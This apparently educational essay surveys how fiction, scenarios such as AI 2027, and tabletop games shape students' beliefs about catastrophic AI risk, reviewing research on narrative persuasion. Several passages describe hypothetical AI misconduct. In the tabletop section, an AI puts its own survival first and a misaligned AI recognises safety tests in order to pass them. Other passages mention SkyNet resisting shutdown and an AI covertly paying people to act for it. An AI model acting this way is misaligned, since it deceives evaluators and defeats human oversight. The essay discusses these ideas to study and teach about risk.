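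Extra details tend to make a story feel more likely, even though each one is another thing that could fail to happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper, they reported asking one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be broken off. Another group estimated the chance of a break in relations for any reason, and gave a lower probability. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

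The 27% applies only to this exact story and isn't an estimate of the risk from AI, because a catastrophe could happen in other ways. For example, OpenBrain might feel the same pressure from an American rival if China never stole the model. If that happened in two-thirds of the cases where the theft failed, the chance of the third step would rise from 85% to 95%, and the total from 27% to 30%. Adding up every such route could give a much higher figure, or a class might decide that most of them fail at the same point.

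Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true and that many of the scenario's details are individually unlikely. He also warns against trying to avoid this problem by always writing down the most probable event. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most probable next month is always an ordinary one, so the story contains no surprises. But the chance of at least one extraordinary event over two years is 52%. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, though critics would then have seized on them.

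A detailed scenario can be worth studying without being probable. "AI 2027" compares its approach to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which don't require anyone to believe that a war will follow the script. Writing out every step exposed questions the team had overlooked, as when they failed to find a believable route to a long pause. The detail also makes the scenario easier to prove wrong, since the prediction in "China Wakes Up" was specific enough to be judged a miss, and a claim as vague as "AI may transform society" would not have been.

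Lifland says the team also chose the scenario form because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and because people are more likely to finish it. The details that help students find a weak step also make it easier to overlook. As a precaution, students can write down a probability for each of the eight steps before and after reading the scenario. If their estimates have gone up, they should be able to name the argument or evidence that raised them.

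### Playing the AI

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, the story can take a different course from the one in *AI 2027*. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen people in which he played the AI. Others played the American president and the president's chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable at the pace set by *AI 2027*.

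His first task was to roll dice for the AI's values, since the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. He rolled badly and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. It therefore started with a motive for self-preservation, which the paperclip maximiser has to derive from its goal of making paperclips.

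The roll teaches something that is hard to learn from reading AI 2027, where what the AIs want is already decided. A teacher could strengthen the lesson by keeping the result secret. Suppose that a 5 or a 6 on one die gives the AI the values its makers intended, and any other number makes it put its own survival first. The safety team then runs a test. An AI with the right values always passes, while a misaligned one recognises the test and behaves well nine times out of ten. A pass therefore raises the chance that the AI is aligned only from 33% to 36%. The safety team can report a good result but has learned almost nothing about the AI's values, and OpenBrain is in the same position in the scenario's April 2027.

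Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence, which limits how well he could play one. A real one could presumably make better plans. The game can show how a misaligned AI might use the opportunities people give it, but it probably understates what such a system could do on its own. It could also overstate the danger, because a person told to play a rogue AI knows they are supposed to act like one.

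In 2026 the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised an *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* lasting three to four hours. The exercise begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. In the published scenario, AI has already surpassed people at everything by that date. Participants take separate roles as the American government, China, the press and public, the AIs, the company's leadership, and its safety team. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else, decides contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn covers one to three months.

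The organisers ask players to do what their characters realistically would, so that the group builds the most plausible future it can. Players of Intelligence Rising instead win by getting ahead of the other teams. Splitting the company into two roles also suits a class, because the safety team has to persuade its own bosses before it can influence anyone else.

Although the exercise aims for realism, its results aren't independent evidence. Tabletop exercises helped shape AI 2027, and the Montréal organisers recommend the scenario as background reading. As in Intelligence Rising, players may act out a plot they already know. A teacher who wants to see what students would do by themselves should run the game first and assign the reading afterwards.

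Adler says the role gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI, but neither his account nor the Montréal announcement includes any test of what players learned. Length is another difficulty, because the Harvard course meets for two hours and 45 minutes a week, enough for five turns and 15 minutes of discussion. A shorter version could start with the committee's vote. Two groups would receive the same memo about the warning signs, except that China would be two months behind in one group's copy and two years behind in the other's. The class could then see whether the longer lead made anyone more willing to slow down.

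## What experiments show about learning and belief change from stories

A student might enjoy a class on *AI 2027*, become more worried about AI, or get better at finding the weak step in an argument, and any of these can happen without the others. Course evaluations, like those from Kentucky and Illinois Chicago, mostly measure enjoyment. Most of these teachers want to teach ethical skill, the ability to notice an ethical problem and reason about it, but hardly anyone has tested for it. The best evidence by far is on belief change, because psychologists and political scientists have run randomised experiments on tens of thousands of people, though seldom in classrooms.

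### Tests of ethical skill

*A Serious Game for Introducing Software Engineering Ethics to University Students* (Michalis and Vasiliki, 2018) reports a before-and-after test of 144 students on a software engineering course who played a story-based game about ethical dilemmas in the profession. The students knew more about software engineering ethics afterwards, and women gained more than men. But there was no comparison group, so students might have learned as much by spending the same time reading a professional code. Knowing more about a profession's rules also doesn't mean that students would notice when a project is about to break one.

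*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that students who had completed any kind of ethics course scored higher than others on two parts of a questionnaire, personal effectiveness and system responsiveness, even after the researchers controlled for demographics and student status. The researchers didn't know what methods the teachers had used, so the result isn't evidence that stories teach better than lectures. Students who already care about ethics may also be more likely to take such a course. The researchers suspect that courses convey the general importance of ethics better than they foster an appreciation of diverse perspectives, which advocates of fiction expect stories to improve.

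No controlled classroom study appears to have compared fiction with case studies in computing ethics. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues on healthcare AI comes closest because it had a comparison group and counted the kinds of harm people thought of, but it tested short machine-written stories and wasn't part of a course.

### Lost in a story

Narrative transportation is a leading explanation of how stories change minds. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feelings focus on the story. They borrow the psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home and returns slightly changed. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room or think of facts that contradict the story.

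Green and Brock suggest several ways that absorption in a story could change beliefs. Absorbed readers are less inclined to argue back, a vivid story can feel like personal experience, and readers who grow fond of a character may adopt that character's views.

To measure transportation, Green and Brock wrote 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Readers rate each from 1 to 7, so totals range from 15 to 105. In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Some students saw it laid out as a newspaper report, others as a short story in a fiction magazine.

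Green and Brock then compared readers whose absorption scores were above the median of 72 with those who scored below it. The more absorbed readers averaged 96 on a 0-to-120 scale of support for restricting the freedom of psychiatric patients, and the less absorbed averaged 87, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The more absorbed readers also thought stabbings were more common, averaging 11.4 on a two-question index, compared with 10.3 for the less absorbed.

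Labelling the story as fact or fiction made almost no difference to how absorbing students found it or what they believed afterwards. When Green and Brock later asked them whether the story was fact or fiction, 32 of the 95 whose answers they analysed got it wrong or didn't know, although the label was in bold type at the top of the first page.

These comparisons do not show whether absorption changed the beliefs, because people who already thought shopping malls were dangerous might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with another 50 students and found that the students' beliefs five to nine weeks earlier did not predict how absorbed they became. In a later experiment with 258 participants and a different story, they used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people's beliefs changed less.

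In a review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) describe how absorption also depends on the reader, the text and the situation. The same story will therefore grip some students in a class and bore others.

The change in belief was not well reasoned, because one murder, even a real one, is almost no evidence of how common stabbings are. Someone who finds a rogue AI more likely after an absorbing story about one has drawn a similar conclusion from even weaker evidence, since the case is invented, unless the story also contained an argument that would be sound without the characters.

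### Learning things that aren't true

Readers pick up specific claims from fiction as well as general impressions. In a 1991 experiment cited by Green and Brock, Gerrig and Deborah Prentice found that readers seemed to absorb even plainly false statements from a story, such as the claim that mental illness is contagious.

In *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) gave students stories that contained weak, unsupported assertions and were set either at their own school or at another one. Only the stories about the other school changed the students' beliefs. The researchers concluded that people accept what they read in fiction unless they make an effort to disbelieve it, and that a familiar setting prompts that effort. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* reports three exact replications by another team, in which students accepted the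 false statements wherever the story was set. These results confirm the main finding that fiction can change beliefs, but cast doubt on whether a familiar setting protects readers from false claims.

The evidence is more reassuring for stories with deliberately unfamiliar settings, such as science fiction. David Rapp and colleagues found in 2014 that people used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from an ordinary one. Readers may find it easier to keep facts about a strange world separate from what they know about their own. If so, a mistake in Forster's story of an underground city should mislead readers less than one in a *Black Mirror* plot or a scenario about next year.

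Students do learn true things from fiction in the same way. In experiments such as those in *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), people read short stories containing information about the world and soon afterwards took a general knowledge quiz. They drew on what they had read, whether it was correct or not. *Using Fictional Sources in the Classroom* (Marsh, Butler and Umanath, 2012), a review for teachers, reports that fiction helps students learn accurate information but is also a potent way to teach them errors.

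Warning students that a story contains mistakes doesn't work very well to keep them from learning those mistakes. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio report that warnings did not reduce students' reliance on the stories, even when the text was easy enough to leave them attention to spare. In the third experiment, pressing a key whenever they noticed an error helped readers, but they still learned some of the errors. Reminding students that "this is only fiction" is therefore less effective than having them check individual claims, as in Goldsmith's old assignment of testing a film's technology against research papers.

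### Seventy-seven experiments

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 77 randomised experiments with 24,380 participants. The stories were films, television programmes, radio dramas and podcasts, on subjects from vaccination to prejudice. Compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one, audiences moved toward the story's message by 0.28 standard deviations in their attitudes, 0.32 in their beliefs and 0.21 in their behaviour. An effect of 0.32 means the average audience member ended up more convinced than roughly 62% of the comparison group.

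Stories made for entertainment had about the same average effect as those made to educate (0.24 and 0.23), so a teacher probably loses little by showing a commercial film. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in the field, where researchers tried not to interfere with how people normally watch or listen. The field result was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A class required to watch a film is more like the laboratory. Effects measured after a day or more averaged 0.20, compared with 0.27 immediately afterwards. The difference wasn't significant, but nearly all the experiments that followed the same people over time found that the effect faded.

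Far fewer experiments have compared stories with non-narrative messages containing equivalent information, which is the comparison a teacher needs when choosing between a story and an article. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14. The stories did slightly better on average, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For attitudes, the plausible range ran from a large advantage for the non-narrative message to a very large one for the story.

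Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that they attract an audience. This matters less in a course where attendance is required, but it matters a good deal for homework, as with the Kentucky students who read the stories but skipped the chapters.

Stories may be especially good at conveying danger. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, combined studies of environmental messages and found that stories raised people's perception of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on how the message presented them. Stories about environmental risks can draw on a long record of real cases, so the same may not hold for AI.

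None of this research shows whether stories build ethical skill. Rahmani and colleagues left out studies of enjoyment and of classroom learning, and they covered no written fiction, which most of the computing ethics courses assign.

### Robots on film

Most research on narrative persuasion uses stories set in the present. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested whether science fiction prepares people for a new technology. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, a film about a retired thief and his robot carer, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length about journalists interviewing the inventor of a time machine. The students rated the two films as almost equally absorbing.

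Students who had watched *Robot & Frank* reported a much clearer idea of what a care robot is. They scored a full point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 about two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use or buy such a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points right after the film and 0.12 later, and neither was distinguishable from zero. With so few students, the 0.16 result is compatible with an effect anywhere from a decrease of a third of a point to an increase of about two-thirds.

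Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect more. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. The evidence for this indirect effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect on clarity, because the researchers assigned the films at random but not the feelings that followed. They also suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can put people off it, which might cancel out the gain, and that a film with a dangerous robot might have had a different result.

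The finding on clarity is also limited, because students rated their own understanding and nobody checked whether they were right. For example, they agreed or disagreed that they could name several chores a robot might do for elderly people. The robot in the film helps with a burglary and lies to its owner, so a student could come away with a very clear but false idea of what existing robots could do.

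Another difficulty is that 21-year-olds may not be able to predict whether they would want a robot carer in old age. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) argue for experiments on technologies that don't exist yet, but they acknowledge that people often mispredict their own feelings even in situations they know well. Predicting how they would feel about an unfamiliar machine in an unfamiliar future is harder.

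### Uploaded minds and terraformed planets

Surveys can cover many more people than experiments can, and a lifetime of viewing, but they are much worse at showing cause and effect. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy (2025) surveyed 1,015 American adults about two hypothetical technologies, mind uploading (copying a person's consciousness into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable). They also asked how often people watched science fiction, how immersed they felt in it, and how closely they followed science and technology news.

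Brewer and Cuddy found that people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support mind uploading. Those who felt more immersed in it were more likely to support terraforming and to expect that people would develop both technologies. These relationships held after controlling for age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, among other factors. People who followed science news were also more likely to support both technologies and expect their development, and this pattern was more consistent than the one for watching science fiction.

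People who watch science fiction films may be more likely to expect mind uploading even if the films persuaded no one. People already excited by such technologies may seek out films about them, or a general enthusiasm for technology may lead people both to watch the films and to expect the technologies. Suppose that half of a population are enthusiasts. Of these, 80% watch science fiction and 60% expect mind uploading, whether they watch or not. Among the rest, 20% watch it and 20% expect mind uploading, again whether they watch or not. Films have no effect on expectations in this example, yet 52% of viewers expect mind uploading, compared with 28% of non-viewers.

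Statistical controls remove such a gap only if the researchers have measured its source. Following science news probably reflects only part of a person's enthusiasm for technology. Brewer and Cuddy also measured everything at the same time, so they can't tell whether the viewing or the opinion came first. They say their data don't allow strong conclusions about cause, and they recommend experiments.

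Tracking the same people over time is a partial remedy. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) tracked a nationally representative American panel. People who followed technology news became more supportive of AI. Science fiction viewing was related to change only in combination with other habits, such as following technology news or talking about technology. A film may therefore affect a student who discusses it differently from one who watches it alone.

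### Stories about the participant's own life

In two other experiments, participants wrote the stories themselves, which is closer to what students do in the Writers Room. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that prompts participants to describe their circumstances, then generates the opening of a story in which some event disrupts their lives. Participants continue the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, a language model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

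The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. In the story, cuts to grants for training medical specialists left the participant waiting 14 months for an appointment. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance and randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group used the system to write about the risk, another read a ready-made story on the same subject, and the third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

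| Effect of co-writing, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

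Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but people's policy views moved far more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because most people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In the science funding experiment, participants who knew little about the subject changed their policy views by 0.32 compared with those who read a story, while better-informed participants hardly changed theirs. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the researchers didn't control how settled anyone's opinions were. They also asked different policy questions in the two experiments, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

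Transportation, or absorption in a story, seems to have mattered less than Green and Brock's theory suggests. Co-writing worked mainly by making the issue feel relevant to people's own lives, and had no effect on transportation beyond that.

About a third of participants' favourable comments on the satellite story described discovering a hidden dependence, such as card payments' reliance on satellites. This counts as learning if the participants were right, but nobody tested them. Some people became so involved in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Others complained that the story never explained how an attack caused the disruption or how better security could prevent it. A *Black Mirror* pitch about a single victim carries the same risk.

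Details also had mixed effects. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the consequences but made others doubt the whole story. One participant called the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where opinions moved more, so a story can strike some readers as exaggerated and still be persuasive on average. The researchers measured everything immediately afterwards, so it is unknown how long the effects last.

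### A talk with no story

Argument can change beliefs about AI without fiction. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the rest of the hour.

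In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They matched the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people present. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%, although 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Newcomers' estimates changed the most.

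| How much they had heard before | People | Average change, in percentage points | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 | 0% | 20% |

This resembles the result for science funding, where people who knew little also changed their views the most. The experts' fall comes from only two people and could easily be due to chance.

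The audience was far from typical. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The matched group leaves out half the audience. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker co-wrote the paper with his interviewer.

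Confidence rose along with the estimates, and it rose most among people who had previously heard little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs and gained clarity. It could also mean that newcomers had heard one side's best case from a practised advocate and, despite Kestin's questions, didn't yet know what it left out. The survey had no question about people's reasons, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

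### Why persuasion isn't teaching

Persuasion researchers count a message as effective if it moves people towards its position, whether or not that position is true. One of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues combined tested whether fiction about conspiracies leads people to endorse conspiracy theories. By their measure, a film that did so would count as persuasive. A teacher who judged a course this way would consider it successful even if it convinced every student of something false.

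Good teaching may move students' estimates in opposite directions. Suppose one student puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% because she thinks computers only do what people tell them, and another puts it at 90% because he read the figure somewhere. After the course, she raises her estimate to 15% because she has learned how training can reward the wrong behaviour, and he lowers his to 60% because he has noticed that the argument he relied on skips a step. The average has fallen from 46% to 37.5%. In a survey like the one at Harvard, it would look as if the course had made students complacent, but both now have better reasons for their estimates.

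One way to test whether students are persuaded by a story's reasoning or just its plot is to give half the class a version with an implausible step. For example, the AI could escape from a computer that has no connection to anything, with the drama otherwise unchanged. If both halves end up equally worried, the plot rather than the reasoning has moved them. Students who are learning to judge such stories should find the implausible version less convincing and be able to explain why.

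Changing how students feel can still be a legitimate aim. A story that makes a harm feel closer may give students a reason to act if they know the right answers in an exam but would ignore them at work. This aim is easiest to defend when the harm is well established, as with software that gives patients an overdose. Well-informed people differ enormously on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a vivid story can push students towards one answer without helping them weigh the others. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that their own system could make an invented risk feel as personal as a real one.

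## Whether fiction makes catastrophic AI risk seem fanciful or sensational

Some people who object to teaching AI risk with fiction expect students to laugh at it, while others expect students to believe too much of it. Their objections amount to four claims: films such as *The Terminator* have made the subject ridiculous, dramatic futures distract people from the harm AI already does, stories give even sympathetic readers a false picture, and frightened people don't act. A teacher needs to separate these claims because they call for different remedies. If the films discredit the subject, avoiding any mention of them would be best, but if they mislead people who take it seriously, showing a film and correcting it would be better.

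### The Terminator comparison

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats the difficulty of discussing existential risk as a danger in itself, because people who can't discuss a risk can't act on it together. It quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who argued in 2013 that a public used to sensational science stories and Hollywood doomsdays may be hard to convince that real catastrophes could happen.

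Press pictures make AI risk seem more sensational, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the institute complains that articles about AI risk typically show an evil-looking robot with a weapon. It says many AI researchers roll their eyes at the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind", and have lost count of similar articles. In the institute's view, these articles summarise the scenario that researchers *don't* worry about.

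Critics can also easily use the comparison to fiction as an insult. The cryptographer Matthew Green once divided the AI safety community into those worried about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, replies that people understand a new danger through whatever examples come to mind, and history has few examples of a technology that threatened to end the world. He points out that experts draw on fiction too.

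Skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks advocates should accept the comparison to the Terminator films. The films are plausible as stories because people may build AI that is more powerful than they are and does not share their goals, and the serious argument rests on the same two ideas. SkyNet, the AI in the films, attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second film because they try to switch it off. This undercuts advocates' frequent objection that the films' machines hate humanity. Skluug argues that an advocate who denies any resemblance and then describes machines wiping out humanity will sound confused or evasive.

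The same essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. In the 1990s people saw news coverage of a comet hitting Jupiter, and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out soon afterwards. Political support for tracking asteroids grew around the same time and has lasted. But the public had just seen a real collision, and there has been no comparable AI catastrophe. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

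### Killer robots in a survey

There is some experimental evidence on whether science fiction films discredit the subject. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe a survey about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using popular culture to frighten people.

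Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of these weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinions. The researchers also tested whether the words "killer robots" affected responses.

Neither the words nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. The most devoted viewers were the only group whose opposition was stronger when they answered the film questions first. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical reasons against leaving decisions about killing to machines.

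The reminder didn't reduce opposition, as it should have if thinking of *The Terminator* made people dismiss the danger. Among fans, it seems to have increased opposition. But a list of titles is a very mild reminder, and the survey didn't measure whether people found the subject silly. As in Brewer and Cuddy's survey, the fans may also have formed their opinions before they watched. Finally, a weapon that does what its owner wants is easier to believe in than an AI that turns on its makers.

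An earlier survey, which Carpenter describes on a political science blog, also found that support for the ban campaign was the same whether or not the question called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But the name did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign, so journalists may be more sensitive to such language than the public is.

### A test on AI experts

Experts might be quicker than the public to dismiss a dramatic text. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. The survey randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings:

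| Reading | Type of text |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | A sober summary of the alignment problem by a leading expert |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | A vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future |
| Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" | A warning that focuses on other technologies |
| A news article from WIRED | A neutral report on preventing the malicious use of AI, with no mention of existential risk |

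Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They also rated how plausible and convincing they found the text.

Russell's text got the best ratings. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but neither the shift nor the differences between the readings were statistically significant. One respondent dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another complained that the writer had simply extended the line on a graph.

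Field concludes that experts tend to prefer arguments from other experts to alarming scenarios. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 per text if evenly divided, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. About 90% of those invited didn't respond. Aschenbrenner's text is also an essay about the future, so the experiment doesn't show how the same experts would have reacted to a short story.

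Some experts may instead be dismissive because they don't know the argument for catastrophic risk. About 63% of those surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea, familiar from the paperclip maximiser, that different final goals lead to similar instrumental goals. Experts who knew it were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suspects that cartoonish versions of the argument have crowded out the real one. But experts who already took the risk seriously may also have been more likely to read about the idea.

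So far, the claim that films discredit catastrophic AI risk rests mainly on the experience of people who have tried to explain the risk. Teachers can't stop students from thinking of *The Terminator*, but they could spend five minutes at the start asking what the film gets right. This gives students who expected nonsense a reason to listen.

### Attention to present harms

Other critics object to how much people talk about AI catastrophe, rather than to how silly it sounds. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes their view, quotes a *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for action on actual risks instead. A week later, a *Washington Post* article called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who compared belief in it to a religion.

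Some critics say speculation about all-powerful AI suits technology companies because it draws attention away from the biased decisions and misinformation that people could hold them responsible for today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whose livelihoods the fear of extinction is meant to protect, and argues that wealthy countries worry about future suffering while ignoring what is already happening elsewhere. It cites misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before language models existed. It also reports that Britain's House of Lords considers apocalyptic concerns exaggerated, although a committee there said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

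The most important reason for teaching comes from an academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, who warned that the easiest risk to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest. The academic praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, which make superintelligence easy to talk about. A lecturer can tell the story of the paperclip maximiser in two minutes, but explaining how a benefits agency's software came to reject the wrong people takes much longer and is less exciting.

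Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about AI's present harms. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

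The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | February (3,000 people, US) | May (3,000, US and UK) | June (4,800, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
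| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The labels take into account that the researchers tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, about three or four of these would appear to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result here that looks like distraction. It just missed significance after the adjustment, and it didn't recur in the larger experiment in June. People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

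This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to bias or job losses, but an absorbing film might affect people differently. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern, which people can feel about both kinds of danger at once, whereas much of the critics' argument is about time and money. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or", but a 13-week course that adds two weeks on rogue AI has to cut two weeks on something else. Teachers can reduce this conflict by choosing material that covers both kinds of danger, such as a story about a company that ignores complaints about a biased system and then gives a more powerful one control of its factories.

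### Fictional evidence

A student can take AI risk seriously and still imagine it wrongly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls one form of this mistake "generalising from fictional evidence". The phrase means drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story, according to *generalization from fictional evidence*, which traces it to a talk he gave in 2003. He set out the full argument in a 2007 essay.

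Yudkowsky first notes that writers choose events to suit the story. Bostrom had observed that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more likely than a heroic victory over an army of robots. Yudkowsky thinks a deeper problem would remain even if readers tried to correct for this. A forecaster can give one outcome a 60% chance and another 40%, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. The title of the film or book then makes all those details feel like a single idea, which hides how unlikely they are in combination.

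Much of the damage from opening a discussion with science fiction happens before anyone starts to argue, because the class focuses on a scenario that nobody had a reason to pick. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely ways that the arrival of powerful AI could turn out. Finding the right one takes ten yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list. Someone who opens by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped all ten. If an hour of careful discussion then convinces the class that the film's future is three times as likely as they first thought, its probability has risen only from about 0.1% to 0.3%.

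Yudkowsky says that people who bring up *The Terminator* know it is fiction but treat it as a precedent, as if it had happened on some other planet. They then ask the questions the film raises, such as who would win the war, and overlook others, such as what different kinds of mind an AI could have. He thinks the worst effect is that borrowed images stop people from imagining anything for themselves. The students who submitted nearly identical ChatGPT plots about sentient machines had a similar problem.

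The objection is strong against using a story as proof, but much weaker against using one to illustrate a separate argument or to suggest a possibility that students then have to justify. Reading several very different stories also helps. Students who have seen only *The Terminator* have one picture of the future. Reading Forster and "Cat Pictures Please" shows them that machines could also cause trouble by looking after people too well or by wanting something trivial.

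### Villains, bodies and rescues

Plots need an opponent the audience can understand, something to look at, and a contest whose result is in doubt. Each of these can distort how people think about AI risk.

In fiction, the AI opponent usually becomes conscious and then turns evil. The Future of Life Institute regards both ideas as misconceptions. Whether a driverless car has feelings makes no difference to someone it hits, and people building a dam can flood an anthill without hating ants. The institute, like Bostrom, sees the danger as a conflict between an AI system's goals and people's goals. A system can have goals in the limited sense that a heat-seeking missile does.

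A dangerous AI wouldn't need a body, though films often give it one because robots are easy to show on screen. With an internet connection, it could make money on the financial markets and pay people to do physical work, and those people wouldn't need to know who they were working for. A student who pictures robot soldiers may look for the danger in robotics laboratories and overlook an ordinary program with access to a bank account.

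The final battle may be the most misleading part. skluug admits that *The Terminator* shows a roughly fair fight in which the machines never do anything especially clever, because there would be no film if people didn't stand a chance. The real worry is worse than the film in this respect. Since the films portray the AI's motive fairly well but its abilities badly, a teacher could play the lines in *Terminator 2* that describe how SkyNet's operators tried to pull the plug, and stop there. Students could then work out what a system that expected this would have done a month earlier.

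### Slaughterbots

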